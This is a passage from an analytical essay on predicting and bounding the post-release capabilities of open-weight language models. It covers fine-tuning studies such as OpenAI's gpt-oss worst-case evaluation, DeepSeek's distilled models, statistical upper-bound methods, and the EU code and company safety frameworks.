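*TuneAhead* shows the gain for a single model. Perplexity on the planned dataset gave a typical error of 6.58 points, and adding other dataset features reduced it to 3.50 without any trial training. The 100-step trial reduced it to 1.47 and used about 5 percent of the compute of a full run, judging by the published savings. But the predictor also needed the 1,300 finished runs. At the paper's main threshold of 55 percent, screening saves 58 percent of the compute for each new candidate, so it would take about 2,200 more candidates to save as much compute as those runs used. A developer who wants to know how capable one new model can become would learn more from the best of the 1,300 runs than from the predictor.

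The RL trials in these studies were not short. Khatri's forecasts typically used half of the final compute, so stopping at the forecast would have saved only half. That saving may be very useful to a company comparing recipes. The forecasts are less useful to a developer worried about someone with ten times its RL budget, because none of these experiments tested a forecast that far ahead.

### A better recipe can pass the plateau

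All these curves describe continued training with the same recipe. Lin's E is the loss after unlimited data of the same kind, and Khatri's A is the pass rate after unlimited compute with the same model, data and algorithm. The risk decomposition also treats the training algorithm as fixed. Even a perfect forecast of a plateau therefore gives only a lower bound on what the best method in M could achieve.

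A developer who fitted a curve to Khatri's early recipe and added the 0.02 margin would have expected the model to stay below 0.54. Changing the arithmetic precision in one layer raised the plateau to 0.61, with the same model and problems. The margin doesn't account for such a change because it covers only differences between repeats of one recipe.

*TuneAhead* has a similar example, in which it predicted a score of 21.2 percent for the run that ended at 20.2. The researchers then lowered the learning rate, adjusted the optimiser, and removed duplicates and outliers from the data, and the same starting model reached 48.7 percent.

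A developer could get a better lower bound by fitting curves for several recipes and taking the highest plateau, or by adversarial fine-tuning. But the fitted curves contain no information about recipes the developer never tried.

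## Released weights: tests before release and gains afterwards

Developers who publish weights seem to make little use of these predictors when deciding whether a model is safe to release. They mostly compare the model with ones that are already public, and a few also fine-tune it to see how dangerous it could become. OpenAI did both for gpt-oss-120b, one of the two releases compared in the first section, before publishing the weights in August 2025.

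### OpenAI's fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, a third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from a dangerous level and they doubted that more fine-tuning would change that.

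They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data, good training infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. These assumptions specify the budget B fairly clearly and the set of methods M more roughly. They started from a nearly finished version of gpt-oss rather than a base model. It had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, so they expected improvement in particular skills and no dramatic general gain. An attacker would start from a similar model, because OpenAI published only the finished one.

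The team mainly compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its risk framework at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in making a known biological threat. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would presumably be below High too. For biology, the team also compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) to see whether the release would give attackers more capability than they could already download. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped with four further tests.

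| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four internal tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, sometimes by very little |
| Biology, four tests with SecureBio | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points above R1-0528 with browsing |
| Cybersecurity, professional competition problems | 3 points lower | Not compared |
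| Cybersecurity, simulated networks | Both at zero without hints | Not compared |

(The three-point gap is from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which tested a slightly different version.)

Fine-tuning helped much more in biology than in cybersecurity. Much of the gain in biology came from the model no longer refusing to answer. Even after fine-tuning, it stayed below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so removing refusals could not raise its scores there, and the small improvement on professional problems was within the margin of error. Most of the remaining failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up on promising approaches too early, which had little to do with security.

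Wallace and colleagues also estimated, from a curve fitted to pass@k, that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 percent of the professional problems. They note that this many attempts may be feasible for someone working privately but would probably deter an attacker who wants to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI had cut several biology-related datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining by about half. Its closed model o4-mini, which did not have this cut and is about equally capable in general, did no better on biology. Wallace and colleagues take this as a sign that attackers may not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on the missing text. But they didn't try this training, and they list it among the ways their study could have underestimated the worst case. The comparison is weak evidence for or against their interpretation, because the two models differ in many other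 respects.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, and that releasing it would add at most a small amount of biological capability to what was already public.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, which measures the capabilities of AI systems. The reviewers received an early draft and some unpublished details, and could question the team for an hour. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. Among other changes, it replaced an outdated virology test and added a protocol-debugging test whose questions were not online.

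OpenAI turned down three of the urgent recommendations. The reviewers wanted it to let the model choose the best of several attempts in every test, but OpenAI had already done this in some tests and expected it to add little in the rest. They also wanted to drop ProtocolQA, a protocol-debugging test, from the criteria for High because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it for lack of a substitute. Finally, they proposed measuring how well an open model could fill in where closed models refuse to help. OpenAI answered that closed models rarely refuse the harmless stand-in questions in these tests, so the result would show little. That is a fair point, but it also means that the tests mostly leave out the requests an attacker would make.

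The study is still the most serious published attempt to measure how capable a released model could become. Its results are lower bounds, for the reasons given in the first section. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, their agent programs were simple, and other methods could do better.

Their comparison with open-weight models errs on the side of caution, because only gpt-oss received the extra training. The result also depends heavily on which models have been released by the time of the comparison. R1-0528 was the best open-weight model available when SecureBio did its assessment. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out while the work was going on, and OpenAI then found that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which would have looked like a bigger advance a few weeks earlier. Wallace and colleagues warn that, over the longer run, a series of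 releases could reach a dangerous level even though each one is barely ahead of the last.

### Release statements in 2026

Few developers seem to have published anything comparable since. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the company tested its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own safety tests, had four outside organisations test for different risks, and ran a fine-tuning study to bring out worst-case capabilities. It concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. The company adds that such a finding is not enough by itself, because a model no more capable than its rivals could still make a harmful skill easier to use.

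Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), Meta distilled this 30-billion-parameter model from the larger Muse. Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, includes training to refuse harmful requests among its safety topics. We can learn little from such training about what the model could do after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

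DeepSeek published a policy on 3 December 2026 that sorts its models into three levels by comparing them with other companies' models. According to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), the policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* gives the conditions for each level.

| Level | Capability | Condition for publishing the weights |
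|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Further risk analysis, strict mitigation and explicit approval |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Evidence of a sufficient safety margin |

Before DeepSeek publishes any model's weights, it tests the model without the safeguards of its hosted service, since those don't come with the weights. This is sensible, but it shows only what the unmodified weights can do, and neither 刘 nor IT之家 mentions tests of fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning can also change how models rank, as the *OctoThinker* variants showed. A model could therefore qualify as L1 when DeepSeek releases it and overtake the strongest open-weight model after others fine-tune it.

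No worst-case fine-tuning result appears to be public for Muse Glimmer, DeepSeek V4, Mistral Large 4 or Alibaba's 2026 Qwen models.

### Six models trained on R1's answers

Older releases allow another kind of test, because we now know what other people built from them. In January 2025, DeepSeek published its reasoning model R1 and six smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning Llama and Qwen models on about 800,000 examples. Most of these examples were worked solutions produced with R1. All six starting models had come out within the previous six months. The table gives their scores on MATH, in percent.

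| Starting model | Released | Base model | Developer's own tuned version | After training on R1's answers (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | September 2024 | 50 | 76 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | September 2024 | 55 | 84 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | September 2024 | 56 | 80 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 58 | 83 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 20 | 52 | 89 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | December 2024 | Not released | 77 | 95 |

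The last column comes from DeepSeek's report on R1. The other figures come from Alibaba and Meta, each testing its own models, except that Alibaba also tested the Llama base model. Alibaba and Meta used the full test of 5,000 problems, while DeepSeek used the 500 problems of MATH-500 and allowed much longer answers. A sample of 500 problems has a standard error of one to two points at these scores, which is far too small to explain the gains.

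The models trained on R1's answers scored 8 to 37 points higher on the mathematics test than their developers' own tuned versions. The smaller gains partly reflect high starting scores, which left little room for improvement. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's share of wrong answers still fell by more than half, from 16 to 7 percent. Llama-3.3-70B also improved in science, from 50.5 to 65.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test.

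Leaked questions are a weaker explanation for Llama than for Qwen. In Wu's completion test, Llama-3.1-8B showed little sign of having memorised MATH-500, yet it gained the most. Some of R1's 800,000 examples may have resembled the test questions, which would make all six gains look larger than they were.

DeepSeek produced these scores with supervised fine-tuning alone, and expected that adding reinforcement learning would raise them further.

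### What the predictors would have shown

Ranking the models by base score would have predicted their final order quite well. Among the five with a base score, only Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest Qwen are clearly in the wrong order. But base scores would have predicted the final scores themselves badly. Llama started 30 points behind that Qwen model and finished five points ahead, and the correlation between base and final scores is only about 0.4. Parameter count predicts the order better, with 14 of the 15 possible pairs right, although the top three models finished within a point of each other. It gives no estimate of the final scores.

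The developer's own tuned score was a safe minimum for the later score, but the gap between the two varied too much to be useful for prediction. The largest gain among the four Qwen models was 14 points. If Meta had assumed that other people could add no more than that to Llama-3.1-8B's score, it would have expected the model to stay below 66 percent.

A line fitted to public models would also have been too low. On the hardest level of MATH, the 98 percent line of Zhang, Jin and colleagues is at 54 percent for slightly more compute than the 7 × 10²³ or so FLOPs used to train Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek's version of Llama missed about 55 of the problems in MATH-500. Even if all of those had been among the 134 problems at the hardest level, it would have solved 59 percent of that level. Its actual score there was almost certainly higher, because some of the problems it missed would have been easier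 ones. The comparison is rough because the prompts and answer lengths differed. It also favors the line, which was fitted to models from as late as March 2025.

Reinforcement learning on the base model would have made Llama's potential look misleadingly low. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Llama-3.1-8B averaged only 22 percent across the mathematics benchmarks after this training. Counts of reasoning habits would probably have suggested low potential too, because Gandhi's Llama models rarely backtracked. Training on R1's solutions taught Llama those habits along with the mathematics, much as behaviour priming did on Countdown. The base model's pass@k also misses gains from training on R1's solutions, as Yue's results for DeepSeek's version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B showed.

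The method most likely to have worked is a short trial with the right kind of data. Lin's results suggest that fine-tuning on a fraction of R1's solutions would have given a good idea of what training on all of them would achieve. But when Meta released Llama-3.1-8B in July 2024, neither R1 nor any other public model that wrote out reasoning of this kind was available to copy from. OpenAI's o1-preview followed in September with its reasoning hidden. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which did show its reasoning, came out in late November, about a week before Llama 3.3. Meta could perhaps have run a small trial on Llama 3.3 in that week. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would have had to guess that a much better teacher model was coming, and how soon.

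### Measuring gains in units of compute

Some researchers have tried to estimate how much post-training adds in general, without reference to a particular model. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, surveyed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, such as fine-tuning, tools, better prompts and choosing among several attempts. Ten points on one benchmark may be harder to gain than ten on another, so they convert every improvement into training compute. Let C be the compute used to train a model, and C′ the compute that a model without the technique would need to match the improved score. The compute-equivalent gain is

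CEG = C′ / C,

assuming that developers spend the compute as efficiently as possible in both cases.

Davidson and colleagues used scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments, and these scores often support only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model with tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much compute, so the gain was equivalent to increasing compute more than 20-fold.

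| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None |
| Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | About 0.1% |
| Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% |
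| The same, plus a majority vote over many answers | Over 6 in science, over 2,000 in mathematics | About 10% |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | About 0.3% |

Most techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a "safety buffer", in which a developer starts taking precautions at a capability level below the one it considers dangerous.

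The size of such a buffer is hard to choose because a technique's gain can vary widely between tasks, as the table shows. The gain can also change with model size, an effect the survey leaves open. The GSM8K formulas of Ruan and colleagues suggest how large this effect might be. For a model with the compute of Llama-2 7B, the formulas imply that prompting it to write out its reasoning helps as much as using about 10 times the compute, which is close to the survey's figure. For a model with ten times the compute of Llama-2 7B, the same prompt helps as much as using about 71 times the compute. A developer who applied the smaller figure to the larger model would underestimate the gain by a factor of about seven.

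The models trained on R1's answers allow a similar check. Llama-3.1-405B used about 53 times as much compute as Llama-3.1-8B, and Meta's tuned version of it scored 74 percent on MATH. DeepSeek's version of the 8B model scored 89 percent, so its gain over Meta's tuning was equivalent to more than 53 times the training compute. The survey's figure for learning from a larger model was about 10 times. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B, that figure would have predicted roughly the score of Meta's tuned 70-billion-parameter model, which used about nine times as much compute as the 8B model and scored 68 percent, 21 points too low. The survey's figure was an average over a range of benchmarks, and nobody in 2023 had a teacher like R1, but a forecaster in July 2024 would have had no better estimate to use.

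In a later write-up for SaferAI, a risk-assessment organisation, Eli and Joel extended the survey's data to try to forecast how compute-equivalent gains grow as people keep adding new techniques to the same base model. This is the right quantity for anyone publishing weights to consider, and they give the release or theft of weights as a main reason for studying it. They call their estimates very rough and say the write-up contains a lot of guesswork. They conclude that existing data is insufficient and that forecasters need new experiments.

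Their priorities are to test dangerous skills directly, instead of using compute as a proxy, and to learn how well the techniques combine. Two techniques with a gain of 10 each might have a combined gain of 100 if they fix different weaknesses, or little more than 10 if they fix the same one. The survey can't settle this even for the pair in its table, cleaned text and majority voting, because the ratio of two gains could be almost anything when only their lower bounds are known.

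## From a prediction to a stated upper bound

A developer who doesn't know how later techniques will combine still has to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Publishing them implies a belief that nobody will make the model too dangerous. The developer could state that belief as an upper bound on how capable the model will become, in a form that others can check later.

An upper bound should specify the methods, budget and time period it covers, and the chance that it will be exceeded. A developer can collect evidence for a claim such as "There is at most a 5 percent chance that anyone using methods known today and budget B will get above 60 within a year." No experiment before release could support the broader claim "No fine-tuned version will score above 60", because it covers methods that nobody has invented and budgets large enough to train a new model from scratch.

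### What the statement has to specify

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Capability measure | Score on 400 unpublished problems about faulty laboratory protocols, with web search and one attempt per problem |
| Permitted methods | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and agent programs that researchers had described publicly by the release date |
| Data and compute | Public data, answers from any model available at release, and $1 million of computing |
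| Time span | One year from release |
| Probability | At most 5 percent that any version exceeds the stated score |
| Trigger for revision | A known version comes within five points of the bound, or a new method adds more than five points to an older model |

The limits on data are easy to overlook. DeepSeek improved Llama-3.1-8B by applying an old method to solutions that didn't exist when Meta released the model. If Meta had stated a bound that limited only the methods, DeepSeek's version could have exceeded it. A bound that also limited the data to what was available at release would have stayed true, even though Llama had become far more capable.

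A bound that covers only methods "known today" leaves out methods developed later. Anyone worried about misuse cares what people will do with the model, whatever method they use. The developer should therefore give a second probability that covers any method that appears within the time span, even though the evidence for that number will be much weaker.

It takes a long record to refute 5 percent bounds, because even accurate ones sometimes fail. If developers published 40 such bounds, about two should fail. If the bounds were accurate and failed independently, the chance of six or more failures would be only 1.4 percent. People who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes are unlikely to publish its scores, so the developer or an outside group would have to look for failures by testing new versions and training some of their own.

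### A bound built from invented numbers

Suppose a predictor estimates that a new model's fine-tuned versions will score 42 on average. For earlier models, the errors in this predicted average had a standard deviation of 5 points. Scores also vary among fine-tuned versions of the same model, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer expects about 200 serious attempts at fine-tuning.

The first step is to go from the average version to the best one. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 200 independent scores is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. This adds 2.75 × 3, or about 8.2 points. The second step allows for error in the prediction. A normally distributed error has a 5 percent chance of being more than 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which adds another 8.2 points:

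bound = 42 + 2.75 × 3 + 1.645 × 5 ≈ 58.5.

The best of 200 scores also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. Combining this with the prediction error increases the standard deviation from 5 to √(5² + 1.2²) = 5.14, which raises the bound to 58.7. Because this is an upper bound, the developer would round it up to 59.

Luo and colleagues, whose theory of short trial runs came up earlier, criticise other forecasters for treating prediction error as a single quantity. Doing so here would mean pooling the two standard deviations, which gives √(5² + 3²) = 5.83 and a 95 percent upper bound of 51.6. That bound is correct for one version picked at random, but 7 points too low for the best of 200.

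The calculation relies on several approximations:

- Real scores may have a longer tail than the normal distribution. The "Benchmaxx" version of Llama-3.2 1B scored 47 points above the next-best version on one benchmark, which a standard deviation of 3 would make practically impossible.
- Attempts are not independent, because people copy each other's data and recipes. This makes the bound slightly too high. The guess of 200 attempts matters less than one might expect, since 2,000 attempts would add only about 2 points.
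- The developer has to estimate the prediction error from earlier models. With only ten of them, the usual correction for a small sample adds another 1.4 points or so.
- The spread of 3 points may come mostly from hobbyists. A few well-funded teams could all score far above the hobbyists' average, and more hobbyist results wouldn't reveal this.

A new method undermines the upper bound far more than any of these except perhaps the last. Suppose a new training method adds 15 points to every version's score. The average rises from 42 to 57, and the expected best score rises from about 50 to about 65. The chance that some version scores above 59 rises from under 5 percent to about 89 percent. The arithmetic was correct, but both standard deviations came from older methods and contained no information about the new one.

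### Quantile regression

Zhang and colleagues fit their 98 percent line by quantile regression, which doesn't assume a normal distribution. But a developer can't use that line directly as an upper bound for a new model's best version. If each of 200 independent attempts has a 2 percent chance of exceeding the line, the chance that at least one exceeds it is 98 percent. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, the developer would need a line that only about one version in 3,900 exceeds. A few thousand fine-tunes are too few to locate such a line, particularly when they come from a few dozen base models. The developer could instead fit a 95 percent line to the scores of each base model's best version, but then each base model supplies only one data point.

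Quantile regression also doesn't guarantee that the right share of new models will fall below the line. Even for the models used for fitting, the share below Zhang and colleagues' line missed its target by an average of 1.8 percentage points within each range of compute. The error was not much larger for the next period's models. A more flexible curve had the same error on the old models and a slightly larger one on the new models, so the line's simple shape wasn't the main problem.

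Zhang and colleagues suggest fitting a new line when a new kind of training recipe puts too many models above the old one. This is reasonable for a company planning its next training budget, but if a developer has already published the weights, the new line comes too late to change that decision.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past forecast errors into an upper bound with a stated failure rate. It needs calibration models, which are earlier base models that the forecaster did not use to fit the predictor. For each one, the forecaster computes the error by subtracting the predicted score from the best score that any version of the model reached within the time span.

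The method assumes that the new model is exchangeable with the calibration models, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 errors is equally likely. The new model's error then has a chance of at most 1/(n + 1) of being larger than all the others. If the forecaster adds the largest past error to the new prediction, the resulting bound fails with at most that probability. A 5 percent bound therefore requires at least 19 calibration models, and a 1 percent bound requires 99. In general, for a failure rate α, the forecaster adds the k-th smallest error, where

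k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

With 18 models and α = 0.05, k is 19. No nineteenth error exists, so the method can't give any finite bound.

Suppose the largest of 19 past errors was 17 points, meaning that the best version of one earlier model scored 17 points above its forecast. The bound for the new model is then 42 + 17 = 59, the same as before but without assuming a normal distribution. This bound depends entirely on that one earlier model. The 5 percent failure rate is also an average over all the sets of 19 models that the forecaster might have had. There is a 14 percent chance that the forecaster's set gives a bound with a true failure rate above 10 percent.

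Real base models violate the exchangeability assumption because models from the same family tend to have similar errors. The 26 much-tuned base models in the data of Zhang and colleagues would be enough for a 5 percent bound if they were exchangeable, but they come from only five companies. In the extreme case where all of a company's models have the same error, a new model from a sixth company has a one-in-six chance (17 percent) of having a larger error than all 26.

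Exchangeability also fails because of time. If the bound covers one year after release, a calibration model's error cannot be fully measured until the model has been public for a year. The calibration models are therefore always at least a year old, and the methods that people will apply to the new model may have existed for only part of the year over which each one was measured, or not at all. A model that thousands of people fine-tune is also not exchangeable with one that hardly anyone downloads.

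Statisticians can correct for some of this by giving more weight to calibration models that resemble the new one. Calculating the weights requires knowing how the old and new situations differ, so nobody can do it for a training method that doesn't exist yet.

### Allowing for better methods

A developer can add a margin for new methods but has to choose its size. If, for the invented model, there is a 30 percent chance that a method worth 15 points appears within the year, then the chance that some version scores above 59 is also about 30 percent. To bring that chance back to 5 percent, the developer would have to state a bound of about 70.

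Both the 30 percent and the 15 points are guesses. In the previous section, models trained on R1's solutions scored 8 to 37 points higher than the developers' own tuned versions. A margin that covered the largest gain would raise the bound from 59 to 96, which would rule out very little. Those gains were in mathematics, where correct answers are easy to check and worked solutions are plentiful. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss hardly changed its results in cybersecurity, so a smaller margin might be enough there, although that experiment tested only one team's methods.

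A developer could get a better estimate by taking base models from two or three years ago, applying each later year's best methods to them, and recording how much the highest score rose per year. The test and the base model would stay the same, so the gain would come from better methods and data. But a big advance helps many models at once, so 30 observations from following ten old models over three years would reflect only three years' worth of new ideas.

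The same exercise can show when to revise the bound after release. Whenever researchers publish a promising method, the developer can try it on the older models and on its own model. If the gain is larger than the margin, the developer knows the bound is probably wrong without waiting for someone else to exceed it.

### From a test score to possible harm

A bound also needs a test with room above the expected score. If the prediction had been 88 instead of 42, the same calculation would have given 105 out of 100. Converting scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the fraction correct, keeps the bound below 100, but if faulty questions stop any model from scoring above 90, two models can both score 90 and still differ greatly in skill. Tests that are too hard cause a similar problem. Both o3 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored zero on OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, so the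 test couldn't show whether either was close to succeeding.

The developer then has to say which score would be dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts risks into tiers according to what a model could help people do. The second tier for chemical and biological weapons is much like the "High" level in the gpt-oss study, with a model's help measured against the tools available in 2021. No test score translates directly into such a tier. OpenAI uses its tests as approximate measures. It notes that some can help show that a model hasn't reached a threshold, but that a high score doesn't establish that it has.

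An upper bound needs this kind of ruling out, which works best if the test measures a skill that the harm requires. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes a compatible approach. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each critical level as the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. If one of those capabilities will stay low even after fine-tuning, that route to harm is probably closed. The argument doesn't cover routes the company didn't foresee.

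Uncertainty about the dangerous level can matter more than the choice of statistical method. Suppose experts put the dangerous level at 65 on the invented test. The best fine-tuned version has an expected score of about 50 with a standard deviation of 5.1, so its chance of reaching 65 is about 0.2 percent. If the experts' estimate also has a standard deviation of 5 points, the chance of reaching the dangerous level rises to about 2 percent. Most developers would find the experts' uncertainty much harder to quantify than the predictor's error.

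### The EU code and the company frameworks

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies for managing severe risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out what such a policy should contain. Its safety and security chapter gives developers of the most advanced models a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI published its governance framework in May 2026, partly to meet the code, but still relies on its older Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

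| Text | Elicitation | Safety margin | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | At least match what relevant misusers could do, with fine-tuning among the suggested techniques | Allow for later gains in capability, weak elicitation and the accuracy of past assessments | Safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the developer distributes the model |
| Google DeepMind | Add the software and computation that later systems will probably use | Alert thresholds for critical levels that a model may reach before its next full assessment | The company may judge that the benefits of release outweigh the risks |
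| OpenAI | Treat one round of elicitation as a lower bound | Treat a threshold as crossed if the company can't rule it out | Safeguards depend on how the company releases the model |

The European code comes closest to requiring a proper upper bound. Before a model goes on the market, the developer has to report why the risk is acceptable, what safety margin it used, and under which foreseeable conditions the justification would fail. The developer must update the report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer. The code doesn't specify whose post-training counts, a significant gap for models with published weights. It suggests watching software repositories and public leaderboards, where a developer might notice other people's versions.

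But the code doesn't specify how large the margin should be or require a numerical probability. A developer may describe a risk as "moderate", or as unlikely with a high impact. The code does require one forecast. Developers must estimate when their own models will reach the next risk tier, and they may give the estimate as a probability distribution. A natural extension would be to require the same forecast for fine-tuned versions of an open-weight model.

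In its section on preventing theft of the weights, the code defines an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. It gives no comparable budget for people who might fine-tune a published model, and it leaves developers to decide which misusers are relevant. OpenAI chose at least a million dollars' worth of computing for its gpt-oss study, but another developer could choose far less and report a much lower worst case.

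The code also reduces the testing required for a model that is "similarly safe" to an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks, and the developer must know of no difference that could materially increase the risk. Comparing the models only before fine-tuning is risky, because models with equal scores at that stage can score very differently after RL, as two of the OLMo checkpoints did. The code tells developers to allow for uncertainty in the comparison, so a careful developer would fine-tune both models first.

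Many open-weight models are probably outside these rules anyway. The chairs who drafted the text assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules for the riskiest models, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 14 times as much as Llama-3.1-8B used.

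Google DeepMind says its evaluations must be conservative because other people may put much more effort into eliciting a model's capabilities than the company puts into assessing it. It also considers improvements in capability after the assessment. Its alert thresholds make good sense for a model on the company's own servers, because the safety buffer only has to last until the next assessment. If the company publishes the weights, it can assess the model again but can't withdraw it, so the buffer has to last as long as people use the copies.

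The framework is much less strict about open weights than about testing. When a model has reached a critical level, Google DeepMind recommends strong protection against theft, but it may accept weaker security if it decides that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. The framework gives no method for comparing them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, also criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

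OpenAI's "unable to rule out" rule shifts the burden of proof in the right direction. The company applied it in August 2026, when tests of its unreleased Astra model led it to announce that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The rule would be stricter if OpenAI applied it to every version that other people could make from published weights. OpenAI's framework doesn't state how improbable a capability must be before the company considers it ruled out, so two careful people could disagree about whether the rule applies to the same test results.

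Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) points to the same weakness at Anthropic and Meta. It credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework, commitments to third-party audits and strong elicitation in some of its tests, but finds that the frameworks of five companies, including these two, have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. This weakness matters most for Meta's open-weight releases, such as Muse Glimmer. If a company hasn't said which level of a skill is unacceptable, outsiders can't tell whether a forecast for later versions exceeds it.

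### Whether to state an imperfect bound

The main argument for stating a bound is that the developer relies on one anyway. A company that publishes weights has judged that the model's future versions will be acceptable, and writing that judgement down lets others criticise the company's choice of methods, budget and time span. It also creates a record that people can check later. Under the European code, developers should consider how accurate similar assessments have been, which nobody can calculate unless those assessments contained checkable forecasts.

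A bound can be useful even after a fine-tuned model exceeds it. The developer can't recall the released weights, but it can warn the people responsible for defences, hold back a more capable successor and widen the margin for its next release. Other developers can do the same if the stated bound was specific enough for them to tell which assumption was wrong.

The argument against stating a bound is that a number can make a weak forecast look strong. "At most 5 percent with methods known today" easily becomes "safe" in a press release. The developer also picks the test, the budget and the predictor. If it calculates bounds with three predictors, each with a 5 percent chance of being too low, and publishes the lowest, the chance that the published bound is too low could be as high as 15 percent. Requiring developers to register the method before seeing the results would help with this, as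 would an outside audit.

Even an accurate 5 percent failure rate is high when the harm would be severe and irreversible. If twenty releases each had an independent 5 percent chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 64 percent. In practice the failures would tend to cluster, because a new method can raise the scores of many models in the same month. The bounds could hold for years, and everyone could come to trust them, before a single advance broke most of them. The successes in those years would be little evidence of how often such advances occur.

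I think a developer should publish the bound but not treat a low one as enough reason to release the weights. The known sources of error are reasonably easy to add up, but the margin for new methods, which could matter most, is a guess, so a low bound can be badly wrong. A bound that reaches the dangerous level even without that margin is a much better reason to keep the weights private.

A developer with a borderline result can also delay releasing the weights, which the European code lists as a possible safeguard. By running the model on its own servers for a year and trying new training methods on it, the developer can see how well the bound holds while it can still withdraw the model. This won't show what people will invent the following year, but it will add a year of evidence about how large the margin should be.
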